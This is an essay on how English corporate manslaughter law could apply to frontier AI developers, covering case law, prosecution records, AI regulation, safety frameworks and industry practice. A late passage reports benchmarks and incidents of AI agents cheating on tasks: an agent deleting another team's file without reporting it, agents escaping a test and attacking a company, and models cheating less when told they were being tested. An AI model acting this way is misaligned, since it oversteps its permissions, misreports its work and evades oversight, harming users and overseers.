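An earlier case over a fall from a factory roof shows the kind of standard that helps a jury. Gilbart (2012), in *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited Sentencing Remarks*, records that the gutter from which workers reached the roof was 280 millimetres wide, against a recognised standard of 600. The prosecution's expert also said that nobody should work within two metres of a fragile area without protection. Jurors can use figures like these without knowing about roofing. Similarly, an expert in an AI trial could say how long careful developers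 spend on a test that the defendant rushed, but could not simply tell the jury that rushing it was grossly negligent.

### Six decided cases

The barristers Sikand and Briggs list the prosecutions up to June 2025 in *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)* (2025). The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) adds some later convictions. This section summarises six of the cases.

| Case | How the person died | Outcome | Fine for corporate manslaughter | Evidence about the organisation |
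|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotswold Geotechnical (2011) | A pit collapsed on an employee taking soil samples | Convicted | £385,000 | Inadequate support for the pit's walls |
| Lion Steel (2012) | A maintenance worker fell through a factory skylight | Guilty plea | £480,000 | No roof training, harness or boards |
| Greenfeeds (2022) | Two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed | Convicted | £2 million | Repeated warnings ignored |
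| Ward Recycling (2024) | A loading shovel struck an agency worker | Convicted | £1.75 million | No safe route for pedestrians |
| North East London NHS Foundation Trust (2025) | A detained patient took her own life | Acquitted, but convicted of a health and safety offence | None | 39 incidents of self-harm in the previous five months |
| UK Athletics (2026) | A metal cage collapsed on a Paralympian | Guilty plea | £350,000 | Same cage used unsecured at about a dozen events |

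Cotswold Geotechnical was the first organisation convicted under the Act. According to Sikand and Briggs, the Court of Appeal upheld a fine that exceeded the company's annual turnover and put it out of business.

Judge Gilbart gave unusually full reasons in *Lion Steel*. Steven Berry, a general maintenance man, went onto the roof in May 2008 to repair a leak and fell 13 metres. Gilbart considered the company's breach gross, even though its safety standards were generally reasonable and it had a way of working meant to keep people off the fragile panels. The risk was obvious, official guidance warned about it, and the company "did far less than was required". It had not trained Berry properly, given him a harness, or put up boards or barriers to discourage him from taking a short cut. These precautions would not have been expensive. By the same reasoning, a developer with a safety framework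 and a good overall record could still commit a gross breach if it badly neglected one serious danger.

Gilbart was also strict about which warnings counted. Prosecutors argued that insurers and brokers had repeatedly told Lion Steel to improve its risk assessments, but no insurer or broker had mentioned the roof at that factory. A government safety inspector had warned the company about fragile roofs in 2006 and advised it to put up warning notices, and Gilbart accepted this as evidence of what senior managers knew. In an AI case, public warnings about the technology in general would probably carry less weight than an internal report that a particular model gave dangerous medical advice.

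The Act had been in force for less than two months when Berry died, so the judge also had to decide whether jurors could hear about events before it took effect. He ruled that they could, but only to decide what managers knew and whether the company's later conduct was gross. If Parliament created a similar offence for AI developers, a court might likewise let jurors hear what a company had known before the law took effect.

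The UK Athletics case shows how a dangerous practice can become normal. Abdullah Hayayei was practising the shot put in London in July 2017 when parts of a discus cage fell on him in strong winds, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *UK Athletics fined £350,000 for corporate manslaughter following death of Paralympian*. *UK Athletics fined £350,000 over death of Paralympian* reports that detectives found photographs from about a dozen events where officials had used the same cage without its restraints. The former head of sport claimed the organisation had never received the cage's base plates. Sky Sports' *UK Athletics fined £350,000 for Paralympian's avoidable death* reports that this was untrue, and that after the death UK Athletics tried to lift a ban on using a second cage.

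The photographs are the kind of evidence of "accepted practices" that section 8 covers. A dozen similar events suggest that nobody with responsibility was checking, whereas one unsecured cage could have been an official's mistake. Repeatedly releasing models before their safety tests had finished would support a similar argument against a developer, even if the earlier releases had hurt nobody.

### What separates convictions from acquittals

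Most of the convictions concern a physical danger that people in the industry understood well and could have reduced by ordinary means. In these cases, ignored warnings are among the most damaging evidence. Kingsley Napley reports that the judge found Greenfeeds had "simply ignored" repeated warnings. A senior manager was also convicted of gross negligence manslaughter and sentenced to 13 years in prison. DH Willis & Sons, convicted in 2023, sent a worker to repair a roof after the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had repeatedly warned it about work at height.

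Other organisations had never properly assessed the risk or planned the work. Stonehurst Estates began a renovation without a demolition plan or risk assessment, and a labourer died when the building collapsed. Aster Healthcare had no bathing policy, and a 93-year-old woman died after staff at a care home it ran put her in a scalding bath. In a third kind of case, the organisation had allegedly undermined its own precautions. An earlier Kingsley Napley article describes the trial of Deco-Pak after a robotic packing arm crushed a worker. The prosecution said the company had allowed people to bypass or disable the machine's safety features, and the jury convicted it.

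In their reported reasons, judges have said more about missing precautions and unheeded warnings than about breaches of written company rules, though the Crown Prosecution Service treats such breaches as relevant. If a developer broke its own safety framework, prosecutors could show the jury a clear document, but they would still have to prove that the conduct fell far below what was reasonable. The breach alone might not prove this, because some frameworks promise more than the minimum a reasonable company would do.

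The acquittals show that a series of warnings is not always enough for a manslaughter conviction. Alice Figueiredo, aged 22, was a detained patient at a hospital run by the North East London trust. Bennett and Alghrani record that she harmed herself 39 times in the five months before her death in July 2015, and that on 18 occasions she had obtained the kind of item she later used to end her life. After a seven-month trial and 24 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter and the ward manager of gross negligence manslaughter. It convicted both of health and safety offences, which do not require a gross breach or proof that the breach caused the death.

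Bennett and Alghrani argue that the prosecution could not connect the failures on the ward with the way senior management ran the trust. That is plausible, but English juries give no reasons. The jurors may have thought that the breach was not gross, or doubted that it caused the death, so their verdict does not establish that 39 incidents do not meet the "far below" test.

In at least two cases, judges have given reasons for stopping a prosecution because there was too little evidence for a jury to convict. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust faced a charge after Frances Cappuccini died following a caesarean section in 2012. The prosecution criticised how the trust had recruited and supervised two doctors, but according to Sikand and Briggs, Mr Justice Coulson held that the alleged breaches were "nowhere near" serious enough to be criminal. In the Wood Treatment case, where a dust explosion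 killed four workers at a mill, the judge ruled that the prosecution could not establish causation, and the Court of Appeal agreed. A developer would probably argue both that its alleged breaches were not serious enough and that the prosecution could not establish causation.

Guilty pleas are also weaker evidence of where the threshold lies than they seem, because a company may plead guilty for reasons other than the strength of the evidence. Lion Steel first offered to plead guilty if prosecutors dropped the charges against three directors. Prosecutors refused, but accepted the plea after the judge had rejected much of their case against the directors. UK Athletics and its former head of sport first denied all charges, then changed their pleas at the same hearing, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *UK Athletics Sentencing Note* (2026). The former head of sport, who had originally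 faced a manslaughter charge, admitted a health and safety offence.

### How often prosecutors bring a case

Sikand and Briggs counted 40 prosecutions and 32 convictions up to June 2025. Their list wrongly records Lion Steel as an acquittal, but the total of 32 is right if the case is counted as a conviction. Of the other eight cases, five ended in acquittal, including one over the flooding of the Gleision mine. Judges stopped two, and prosecutors appear to have withdrawn the charge in the eighth. Six of the eight still led to a conviction for a health and safety offence.

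Official figures are slightly different. The Crown Prosecution Service listed 43 concluded cases in June 2024, in reply to a freedom of information request, according to the workplace safety magazine Hazards. Its *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* explains that such figures come from a manual review of files and go back only to 2011. The two counts may also differ in how they include cases with several defendants. Either way, prosecutors have brought two or three cases a year, while campaigners had projected about 45. In Scotland, trade union researchers found no recorded prosecution for corporate homicide since 2008, according to RoSPA, an accident prevention charity.

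Kingsley Napley describes three more convictions, of UK Athletics, Fairytales Day Nursery and Cotswold Rainwater Services, which bring the total to at least 35. All three pleaded guilty, as did at least 12 of the 32 on the earlier list. That number may be higher because the list does not always distinguish a guilty plea from a jury's verdict. Kingsley Napley reports that every conviction between 2018 and 2021 followed a guilty plea.

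About four in five prosecutions have therefore succeeded. Convictions are rare mainly because prosecutors bring few charges, and much less because juries acquit. This makes the record a poor guide to what would happen if prosecutors brought harder cases.

Lawyers and academics agree that most of the defendants were small firms, though no official figure shows the share. One likely reason is that senior managers' part in a failure is easier to prove in a small firm. The law firm Burges Salmon considered it unusual for prosecutors to charge an organisation as large as UK Athletics, which had revenue of £16.4 million. Lion Steel had 142 employees and a turnover of about £10 million. The leading frontier developers are much bigger, so a case against one of them would have little precedent.

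### Years between a death and a charge

Simple cases can move quickly. Cotswold Rainwater Services pleaded guilty and was sentenced within about two years of a worker's electrocution in 2024. In *Lion Steel*, however, prosecutors took more than three years to bring charges, a delay the judge called unreasonable. UK Athletics first appeared in court in January 2025, seven and a half years after Hayayei's death. Detectives in that case reviewed over 1,500 documents and took 160 witness statements, according to the Metropolitan Police's *National sports body sentenced for corporate manslaughter*.

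The Didcot case has taken longer still. Four demolition workers died in February 2016 when part of a power station collapsed. The Construction Index's *After a decade, Didcot charges brought* (1 December 2026) reports that two companies and five people face charges. Yakutina's *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges* names the companies as Coleman and Company and Bluebell (Leeds), both charged with corporate manslaughter and health and safety offences. No court has yet heard the evidence, and the first hearing is due in February 2027, eleven years after the collapse.

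The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. On 30 September 2026, the Metropolitan Police sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations, including a government department and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Possible charges include corporate manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges by the tenth anniversary of the fire.

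A public inquiry found that the Grenfell Tower fire was avoidable and blamed failings by manufacturers, contractors, regulators and government. But this does not establish that any one organisation committed a gross breach that caused the deaths. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect prosecution to be difficult because there are many potential defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex. A death involving an AI model could raise the same problem if several companies helped build and deploy the model.

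Long delays would be especially problematic in an AI case. The time between the Didcot collapse and the charges is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Jurors would have to judge a release decision by what was reasonable at the time, using evidence about models and testing methods the industry had long since abandoned. The developer might no longer have a working copy of the model, and most of the people who tested it might have left.

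### The criticism from healthcare

Bennett and Alghrani argue that the Act has failed in healthcare, where no NHS trust has been convicted. They draw on patient safety research, which finds that serious harm often results from several weaknesses at once, such as poor staffing, unclear procedures and a mistake by a clinician. The psychologist James Reason compared a hospital's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with a patient coming to harm when the holes line up. The Act was supposed to cover such failures, but Bennett and Alghrani think its requirements make them very hard to prove in a large organisation.

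Part of their criticism is that section 8's factors are too general to show jurors how a hospital creates or controls risk, so jurors' attention returns to what individual doctors and nurses did. They propose a new section 8(4A) for healthcare, which would invite jurors to consider, among other things, whether the organisation had acted on national safety alerts, met staffing standards, protected whistleblowers and given its board proper oversight of safety data. The evidence would come from documents such as board minutes, staff rotas and records of employees' concerns.

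The proposal would not change the threshold. Section 8 already lets jurors consider all of this evidence if it is relevant, and they would still have to find that the conduct fell far below what was reasonable. The list might, however, change which evidence lawyers gather and which questions jurors ask. A similar list for AI could point jurors to a developer's test reports, warnings from its staff and the record of who approved the release. It would be harder to write because the healthcare list relies on national alerts and staffing standards that already exist.

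One reply to Bennett and Alghrani is that convictions are meant to be rare. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the offence as one for "the most serious corporate failings", and health and safety law covers less serious ones. On this view, the system worked in the North East London case. The jury found that the trust had failed to protect a patient, but convicted it only of the lesser offence because it was not sure that the trust had committed the more serious one.

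This reply explains why there are few convictions, but not why so many of them are of small firms. Large organisations may commit fewer gross breaches because they have better safety systems, or their breaches may be just as bad but harder to prove. The prosecution record cannot settle the question, because it contains only cases that prosecutors thought they could win. If proof is the main obstacle, a frontier developer could fall far below the standard and never face a charge.

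## What could be expected of a frontier developer

In *Lion Steel*, the prosecution's expert could compare a gutter with a recognised standard width. Jurors judging an AI release would have no such benchmark and would have to decide what was reasonable from foreign laws, the company's own promises, its competitors' practices and expert opinion.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which broadly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties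 have applied to new models since August 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model, leave a margin for error, and release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

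The chapter also covers how the company organises itself, which makes it unusually relevant to management failure. The company must say who, from the board down, is responsible for each risk, give those people enough staff, money and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns. A prosecutor could compare these commitments with the company's budgets and emails.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A developer may comply with the Act in other ways, so refusing was not in itself a failing. The Code could also mislead jurors, because each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. Two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

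California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outsiders took part. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act copies much of this wording but gives developers less time to report an incident.

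| Rules | In force in December 2026? | Main duties before release | Time allowed to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, and the Commission has had power to fine developers since August 2026 | Test the model, judge whether the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | 10 days for a death, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
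| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires leading developers to pay for an independent audit every year to check that they are following their own frameworks. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way of checking this. New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Illinois law also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers (DWT, *Illinois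 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The federal government opposes these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI development. By late October 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* identifies Colorado's separate AI law, not SB 53, as the test case in the courts.

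Even a successful federal challenge to SB 53 would matter little to an English jury, because a ruling that only Congress may regulate the subject would not mean that the precautions were unreasonable. Publishing safety frameworks also has support beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on it despite the federal opposition, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws already passed.

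### Gaps in these rules

The American laws mostly regulate what a company must disclose and set no standard for how safe a model must be. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against severe harms, but the governor vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that its largest penalties fell from $30 million to $3 million.

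A ban on unreasonable risk would have required courts to answer almost the same question as a corporate manslaughter jury, and American judges might by now be developing case law on what a careful developer does. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends starting with transparency on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a testing method into a statute, but a weaker objection to a general duty of reasonable care, which courts have adapted to new technologies for a century.

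The laws also concentrate on disasters. Under the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people in a single incident, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 has a similar threshold. Most of the deaths in the lawsuits against chatbot companies would fall far below it, since each case involved one user or a few victims. A developer could obey both laws and still have no system for responding to suicidal users.

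Since January 2026, another Californian law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide. The procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. For a death like the one in *Garcia*, jurors would probably learn more from this law than from any of the rules on frontier models.

Another weakness of these laws is that they identify frontier models partly by the computing power used in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such thresholds missed early "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later stages of training. Ball would rather regulate the company as a whole, including its internal processes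 and the models it uses only in-house. The 2007 Act already takes that approach, so a jury would not need to decide whether a model met a technical threshold.

### Whether the rules count under section 8

Jurors must consider a breach of "health and safety legislation", but the 2007 Act limits that phrase to legislation made in the United Kingdom, so breaking the EU AI Act or SB 53 would not count. The Code of Practice would not qualify as health and safety guidance, because the EU's AI Office does not enforce British health and safety law. Advice from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, would not qualify either, because AISI has no enforcement powers.

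The Online Safety Act 2023 is a possible candidate among British statutes, because it requires some online services to assess the risk of users encountering content that encourages suicide. However, Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines, and a judge would have to decide whether it deals with "health and safety matters". The position would be much clearer if Parliament passed its own version of the European duties and described their purpose as protecting life.

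For now, jurors could consider foreign rules only as one of the other matters they may think relevant. The rules would still be useful evidence of what was practical. Suppose a developer released a model in Britain but waited another month to launch it in Europe, until it had finished a required risk assessment. It could not easily tell a jury that waiting for the assessment before the British release was impossible.

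A developer that had followed the rules would use them in its defence. It could cite *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), in which workers in the knitting industry had lost some of their hearing. The Supreme Court held that most of the employers could reasonably rely for years on an official noise code, although the code left some workers at risk. But it also held that two companies that understood the danger better should have acted sooner. A frontier developer usually knows far more about its model than any regulator, so it would look more like those two companies. It would also be relying on a foreign code that let it set its own limit.

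### The developer's own safety framework

A company's safety framework can help to prove that a precaution was practical, besides showing that the company foresaw a danger. If the company promised a particular precaution in its framework, it must have thought at the time that it could take it. SB 53 already penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the RAISE Act will do so from January.

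A framework can be too vague for anyone to prove that the developer breached it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It had found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

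A criminal jury would probably have to give OpenAI the benefit of that doubt, at least on whether it broke a promise. But the prosecution could ask who decided what the framework meant, and when. If staff settled on an interpretation before testing began, that would look like ordinary management, but an interpretation that first appeared a few days before the launch would be harder to defend.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until several weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency promises it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google told *Time* that it was keeping those promises and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model. If that is right, the late model card resembles a late inspection report, which matters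 much less to a jury than a missing inspection. The delay would be more serious if Google had not finished the tests either.

Companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

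Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The new policy promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead.

Both changes rest partly on what competitors do, and a jury might accept some of that reasoning. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, releasing another model that has it may add little risk. Anthropic could also argue that the public benefits from having a cautious company among the leaders. Losing customers to a rival, by contrast, is a cost to the company. Jurors could weigh it, but a haulage firm could make the same argument for letting its drivers work while exhausted.

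When and why a company changed its safety framework would matter more than the fact that it did. Frameworks should change as developers learn, and treating every amendment as suspicious would discourage companies from correcting mistakes. A company would have a good explanation if it removed a test after finding that the test measured nothing useful. If it removed the test because a model was about to fail it, the amendment would be evidence of how the company treated safety.

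The main danger in relying on frameworks is that jurors might punish the company that promised most. Suppose one developer promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, while another has never promised outside testing or done any. Measured only against their own promises, only the first has failed. The Illinois audits have the same limitation, because they check each company's compliance with its own standards.

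Jurors could avoid this result by treating a framework as evidence of what was possible rather than as the standard itself. The first developer's promise would then count against the second as well, because it shows that a company in the same business thought outside testing was practical. Jurors would still have to base the standard on what was reasonable for both developers.

### Industry practice

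English courts often judge skilled work by what others in the field do. In *Bolam* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors had neither restrained him nor given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about the value of both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

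The House of Lords qualified that rule in *Bolitho* (1997), a case about a two-year-old who suffered severe brain damage in hospital. It held that expert opinion must have a logical basis and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected that judges would only rarely reject the opinion of respected doctors.

A developer would probably rely on *Bolam* by calling witnesses from other AI companies who would have released the model after similar testing. These witnesses probably would not count as a responsible body of opinion in the way that doctors do. Medicine has thousands of practitioners, professional regulators and long experience of which treatments harm patients. Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them would benefit from a low standard. *Bolitho* would let the prosecution ask whether these companies had each concluded independently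 that a week of testing was enough, or had copied one another's schedules.

A court might instead compare developers with employers. Under *Stokes v GKN* (1968), an employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad in the light of common sense or newer knowledge. The employer must keep up with developing knowledge, and may have to take extra precautions if it knows more than most employers about a risk. This rule suits frontier developers better than *Bolam* does, because they discover many of the dangers themselves.

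A defendant can be negligent even if it followed the usual practice of its trade. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners at fault because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device. Similarly, in *Edward Wong Finance* (1984), the Privy Council found solicitors in Hong Kong negligent although they had followed the usual local practice.

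The precaution in *The T.J. Hooper* was cheap, already on sale and clearly effective against a known danger. Some precautions for AI fit that description, such as showing a crisis helpline to a user who mentions suicide. An experimental method for detecting deception inside a model would not, because nobody yet knows how reliable such methods are.

Kierans and colleagues use the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards may already have legal force in the United States. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The case supports only part of that argument. It establishes that following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability. But a voluntary standard could also be too low, or require paperwork that doesn't protect anyone, so courts would still have to decide whether a particular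 precaution was worth taking.

Current practice at the leading companies is much more elaborate than in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests of biological, chemical and cyber abilities, an assessment of whether the model could speed up AI research, an account of the safeguards and a chapter on internal deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes testing a model and monitoring it during training and use, and explains where each method falls short. Governments also take part in testing. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI tested an earlier OpenAI model before its public release.

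Such documents would help a prosecutor show what a well-funded developer could do in late 2026. They would be poor evidence of what was reasonable in 2024, when many of the methods did not exist. They might also make a company look more careful than it was, since a long report can describe many tests that had no effect on the decision to release.

### Comparisons between developers

Several organisations grade developers against one another. For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to assess seven companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. A defendant outside that group could have argued that most of the companies surveyed reported no such tests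 either. The prosecution could have replied that three direct competitors had already shown that testing was feasible.

Grades like these concern management directly, because they are based on policies, staffing and published procedures. But they depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a company could get a low grade despite careful private work, or a good grade for a policy that its staff ignore. The graders also choose how much each subject counts, and the institute has a public position on how dangerous AI is.

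Other comparisons test the models themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own results. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done.

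| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A gap this large suggests that a much lower rate of cheating was achievable by late 2026. That could matter in a case like the imagined attack on a hospital, where an agent exceeds its permissions to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, so developers can no longer dismiss such behaviour as theoretical. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also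 reports research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

The figures are much less informative about how each company is run. Google DeepMind produced both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one with the highest rate, 62.8%. That difference more likely reflects changes in training between models than differences in the quality of management, although Google's managers still decided to release both.

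Rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Gray Swan found the two Claude models equally likely to cheat, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2. In one of peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was a test of its behaviour. The margins of error are also wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's results), so a jury should not treat small differences between companies as meaningful.

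Test results can still lead investigators to evidence about management. A prosecutor could ask whether xAI had measured how often Grok 4.7 cheated before releasing it, who saw the result and what they decided. If xAI never measured it, the prosecutor could ask whether a careful developer would have. A high rate might be consistent with good management if managers had discussed it and, for example, restricted the agent to tasks where cheating could do little damage, but it would be strong evidence of management failure if they had ignored it and sold the agent to hospitals.

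Gray Swan published its results in December 2026, so they cannot prove what a company knew when it released a model in the summer, but they give developers notice from now on. A company that keeps selling an agent unchanged after an outside test has found serious faults is in a similar position to an employer warned by a safety inspector, provided the warning is specific enough to act on. The defence might reply that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

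Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine an AI system's "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care, using its built-in safeguards as evidence of how careful its makers were. This could work well when a safeguard is plainly missing. It is less reliable when a safeguard exists but fails, because the company may have built it carelessly or may have taken every reasonable step, and courts could tell which only from the company's records and staff.

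### Where experts agree and disagree

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to defeat the safeguards. The survey was small, and an expert can think a company should take a precaution without considering its omission a gross breach. But the Code of Practice has since adopted most of these practices, and the largest developers say they follow them.

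Ball, who is sceptical of central regulation, arrives at a similar list by asking which jobs only the developer can do. The list includes making models harder to manipulate, watching for illicit requests and giving models to government for testing before release. Kierans and colleagues add lessons from the nuclear industry, citing research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want AI companies to record how they trade risks against other goals.

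Taken together, these sources suggest that most experts would see a serious failing if a frontier developer did not:

- test a new model for the gravest dangers it could foreseeably pose, and allow enough time and skilled staff to do so before release;
- have people try to defeat the safeguards on which the release depends;
- let someone outside the team that built the model examine the results;
- watch for serious misuse of a model that it runs as a service;
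- give a named person the authority to delay a release, and record why that person approved it;
- investigate specific warnings from staff, users and outside testers, and act on those that prove sound.

Failing to do something on this list would not automatically be a gross breach. A developer might reasonably test a small update less thoroughly than a new model, for instance, but it would have to explain why.

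Other practices divide the experts. A developer that chose one side after considering the arguments would have a strong defence under *Bolam*, provided its reasons survived the scrutiny that *Bolitho* requires. The main disagreements concern:

- whether to publish the weights of the most capable models. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change;
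- how much access outside testers need, and whether a company should be free to release a model over their objections;
- how thoroughly to test a model before employees use it. Kierans and colleagues fear that companies will rely on powerful systems internally for long periods, while the RAISE Act requires only a summary of the risks every three months;
- whether a competitor's release of a similar model justifies weaker safeguards;
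- how much risk is acceptable, and whether anyone can usefully express it as a number;
- when a company should read a user's private conversations, or alert the police or a relative about what they contain.

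## Why the judgement is harder than for a ferry or a mine

Jurors judging an older industry can usually rely on settled rules and long experience of what goes wrong, although experts in every industry disagree about some precautions. The cases of a ferry that capsized in 1987 and a Welsh mine that flooded in 2011 show how much such knowledge helps. Neither case ended in a conviction, for reasons that also matter for AI.

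### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ferry capsized within minutes. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, although the official report confirmed only 188 deaths.

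Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, found that three men on board had made mistakes. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but left the car deck because he thought he had seen the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and sailed without checking.

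The company's orders made these mistakes more likely and more dangerous. Captains had to assume that a ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, so they heard nothing whether the doors were closed or the man responsible for them was asleep. The orders also required the chief officer to be on the bridge at about the time he should have been watching the doors. A manager at Zeebrugge had urged staff to get the ships away 15 minutes early.

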